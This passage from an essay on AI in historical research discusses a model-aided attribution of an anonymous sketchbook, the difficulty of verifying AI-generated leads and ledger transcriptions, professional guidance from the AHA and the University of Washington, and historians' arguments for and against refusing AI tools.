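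In the first post, Humphries thought it unlikely that a person could replicate the model's work, but two people already had. Before the second post appeared, Humphries conceded in an interview with *Business Insider* that people could do the same research, but said they would have to check hundreds of names from the sources one by one, and few would give years to it. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarised the interview in *历史学家用AI查明200年匿名素描本作者，称AI仍有局限、自己对它很矛盾* (2026).

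OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, praised the model for solving a major historical mystery, which overstated the importance of a little-known sketchbook. Historians reacted more calmly and asked how Humphries had done it. A Yale librarian welcomed the identification, but the university had not acted on it by late November.

Some critics argued that this kind of puzzle does not represent what historians do. Humphries replied that Zettek, a professional public historian, had been working on the same one for years. That answers the objection for attribution, but an artist's identity has one right answer, which a single document can settle. Humphries's success is not evidence that a model can decide how important the fur trade was to relations between Britain and the United States, a question on which historians may differ even when they agree on every document. One success also cannot show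 how often such searches fail. Humphries claims less than some admirers do, is ambivalent about the technology, and does not use AI to write.

### Findings that arrive faster than checks

Humphries writes in the December post that historians can't keep pace with agents that do years of work in minutes. That is probably true of proposing candidates but not of confirming them, because the model's 22 minutes did not include ordering microfilm and reading a diary of some 162 handwritten pages.

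Suppose an agent produces a lead every 22 minutes, or 21 in an eight-hour day. If a historian needs a week to confirm or reject each one, a day's output takes 21 weeks to check, and running more agents only adds to the backlog. If 80% of the leads are right, about four of the 21 are wrong, and nobody knows which four until someone has checked them.

Mathematicians can partly solve the problem of verification with software. The proof checker Lean could verify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 before human experts understood it. Historians have no program that can verify an attribution, because the evidence may be on paper in an archive with limited opening hours.

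A few historical sources contain their own checks. Humphries had GPT-6.2 Astra correct an 8,002-row transcription of the Shipboy & Henry daybook, a ledger in pounds, shillings and pence. Within a few hours, the model checked quantities, prices and totals against one another and went back to 353 page images to fix the transcription. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 had done the same job less thoroughly.

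This works well for numbers, but checking the arithmetic can't reveal a misread customer name. It can also lead the model to correct the clerk's own mistakes, as in the test with deliberately wrong sums. A historian who uses this method should ask for a list of every change and inspect the ones where the new figure makes the sum correct.

The pressure to skip checks will grow with the number of findings. A graduate student with 21 plausible discoveries and a deadline has a reason to publish some of them without checking. Other scholars would then cite them. Archivists will also have to do some of the checking, as they already do at the Library of Virginia. People who work slowly may also lose credit. Humphries wrote the December post partly to make sure Zettek and Patterson got theirs.

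The sketchbook case suggests a way to manage the queue of leads. The model proposed a name together with a document that could prove the name wrong. Historians could ask for such a test with every lead and start with the decisive tests that take the least work. If they publish leads they haven't checked, they could label them as unconfirmed and state what evidence is missing.

### What professional bodies advise

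The American Historical Association's July 2025 principles apply to teaching and include a sample table of acceptable uses for courses. The University of Washington committee's December 2025 report also covers research, task by task. Where the two overlap, the Washington report is usually stricter.

| Task | American Historical Association | University of Washington Department of History |
|---|---|---|
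| Finding literature | Acceptable if the user checks every reference and searches elsewhere too | Make a list by traditional means first, then use AI to look for gaps |
| Summarising scholarship | Acceptable as a starting point, never in place of reading | Not recommended for literature reviews |
| Developing ideas | Acceptable, sometimes with a citation | Not recommended for research questions or arguments |
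| Writing the text | Never acceptable to submit as one's own | Not recommended |
| Correcting language | Acceptable for grammar and syntax | Reasonable if the author reviews the changes |
| Transcribing | Not in the table | Possible, with validation and published error rates |
| Translating | Not in the table | Not recommended; at most a rough draft, in a language the user can read |

The association considers blanket bans on AI impractical, and the Washington committee writes that opting out is not an option. Both also put reading first. The committee advises historians to browse an archive before they let a model survey it, because browsing first leads to better questions.

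The committee's advice against translation from a language the user can't read follows from the second half of the definition of reliability, since such a user can't notice mistakes. But the advice assumes that historians work alone. Someone studying Ottoman tax disputes could use rough translations to find the twenty documents that matter, then pay a specialist to read them, whereas a complete ban would leave all the documents unread.

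Some of the general claims in both texts have quickly become outdated. The association's principles state that AI can't surprise historians with unpublished materials and that non-digitised sources are inaccessible to it. GPT-6.2 Astra could not open Chabot's diary, but it found out that the diary existed, predicted what it would show and told Humphries where to get it. The practical rules have held up better. The association's rule against citing unchecked references, for example, would be sensible however good the models became.

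A separate American Historical Association committee, chaired by William G. Thomas III of Montana State University, is responsible for research standards. Its ten members include staff of two university presses and Columbia's Matthew Connelly, who works on History Lab's chatbot. Including publishers is useful because journals can require authors to supply error rates and logs, which departments can only recommend.

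Individual historians have begun to write practical guides too. In *Agency and taste*, Poy (2026) recommends Yaniv Fox's short book *Using Generative AI in Historical Practice*, which explains the steps for beginners and includes an example of searching Augustine's *Confessions* by meaning.

### Delegating little, and the costs of refusal

Some historians would hand over much less to AI than even the Washington committee allows. Hitchcock (2026), in *History is a human craft*, argues that people in a history classroom should usually refuse when an AI tool offers to do something for them. Historians have no fixed rules for deciding which facts belong in an account and how prominent to make them, and they make many of these decisions while they read and write. Hitchcock compares the work to carving, and doubts that anyone can divide it into separate tasks and delegate some of them.

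Hitchcock also objects on political grounds that companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek are gaining influence over how people tell history, although their only interest in it is commercial. If a model doesn't answer a question about Tiananmen Square, that is the result of someone's political choice.

The argument about choosing is convincing for writing and interpretation, and Hitchcock accepts that historians need not work without any technology. It is weaker for earlier work, such as deciphering sources. In his newsletter, Humane Ingenuity, the historian Dan Cohen recalls the monotony of reading hundreds of letters and notebooks in the mathematician George Boole's drifting handwriting. Cohen had an idea about the emotions behind Boole's logic, but had to get through the handwriting first. He probably learned something about Boole along the way, though many of those hours probably taught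 him nothing.

Refusing to use language models also limits what anyone can know. The Straits Times mentions a collection of ten million Hebrew pages that AI is helping people to read. One person reading a hundred pages a day would need about 274 years to finish it. Subjects that attract few scholars may be studied only if a model can help. Active History's *AI and Collaboration* (2026), a series by historians who use the tools, includes Jessica Jack's account of studying Saskatchewan's smallest settlements with a language model.

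Oliver (2026), in *AI and the future of the humanities*, makes the most direct case against refusal. Oliver doubted a claim that few eighteenth-century moralists apart from Adam Smith used the phrase "self-command", and spent about 45 minutes questioning Claude and GPT-6 Astra about it. Oliver argues that people may prefer to learn about the past from other people, but that they also want the truth on a question like this. If they have to choose between human work and AI that gives them more of the truth, Oliver wonders how long they will keep choosing the human work.

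That choice exists only if the AI's answers are true and somebody can show that they are. A scholar can check an answer about "self-command" by searching digitised books for the phrase and reading the passages. Where nobody can check the answers, scholars who refuse the tool may lose no knowledge, because an answer of unknown quality adds little.

Scholars also have to learn how to check a model's work. The Washington committee fears that if graduate students let models do their dissertation research, they will never learn the skills needed to cross-check the results. A project that uses a model to transcribe registers could teach students these skills, because it needs people to read several hundred lines from the page images without seeing the model's version. Students who did that would learn the clerks' handwriting while measuring the model's errors.
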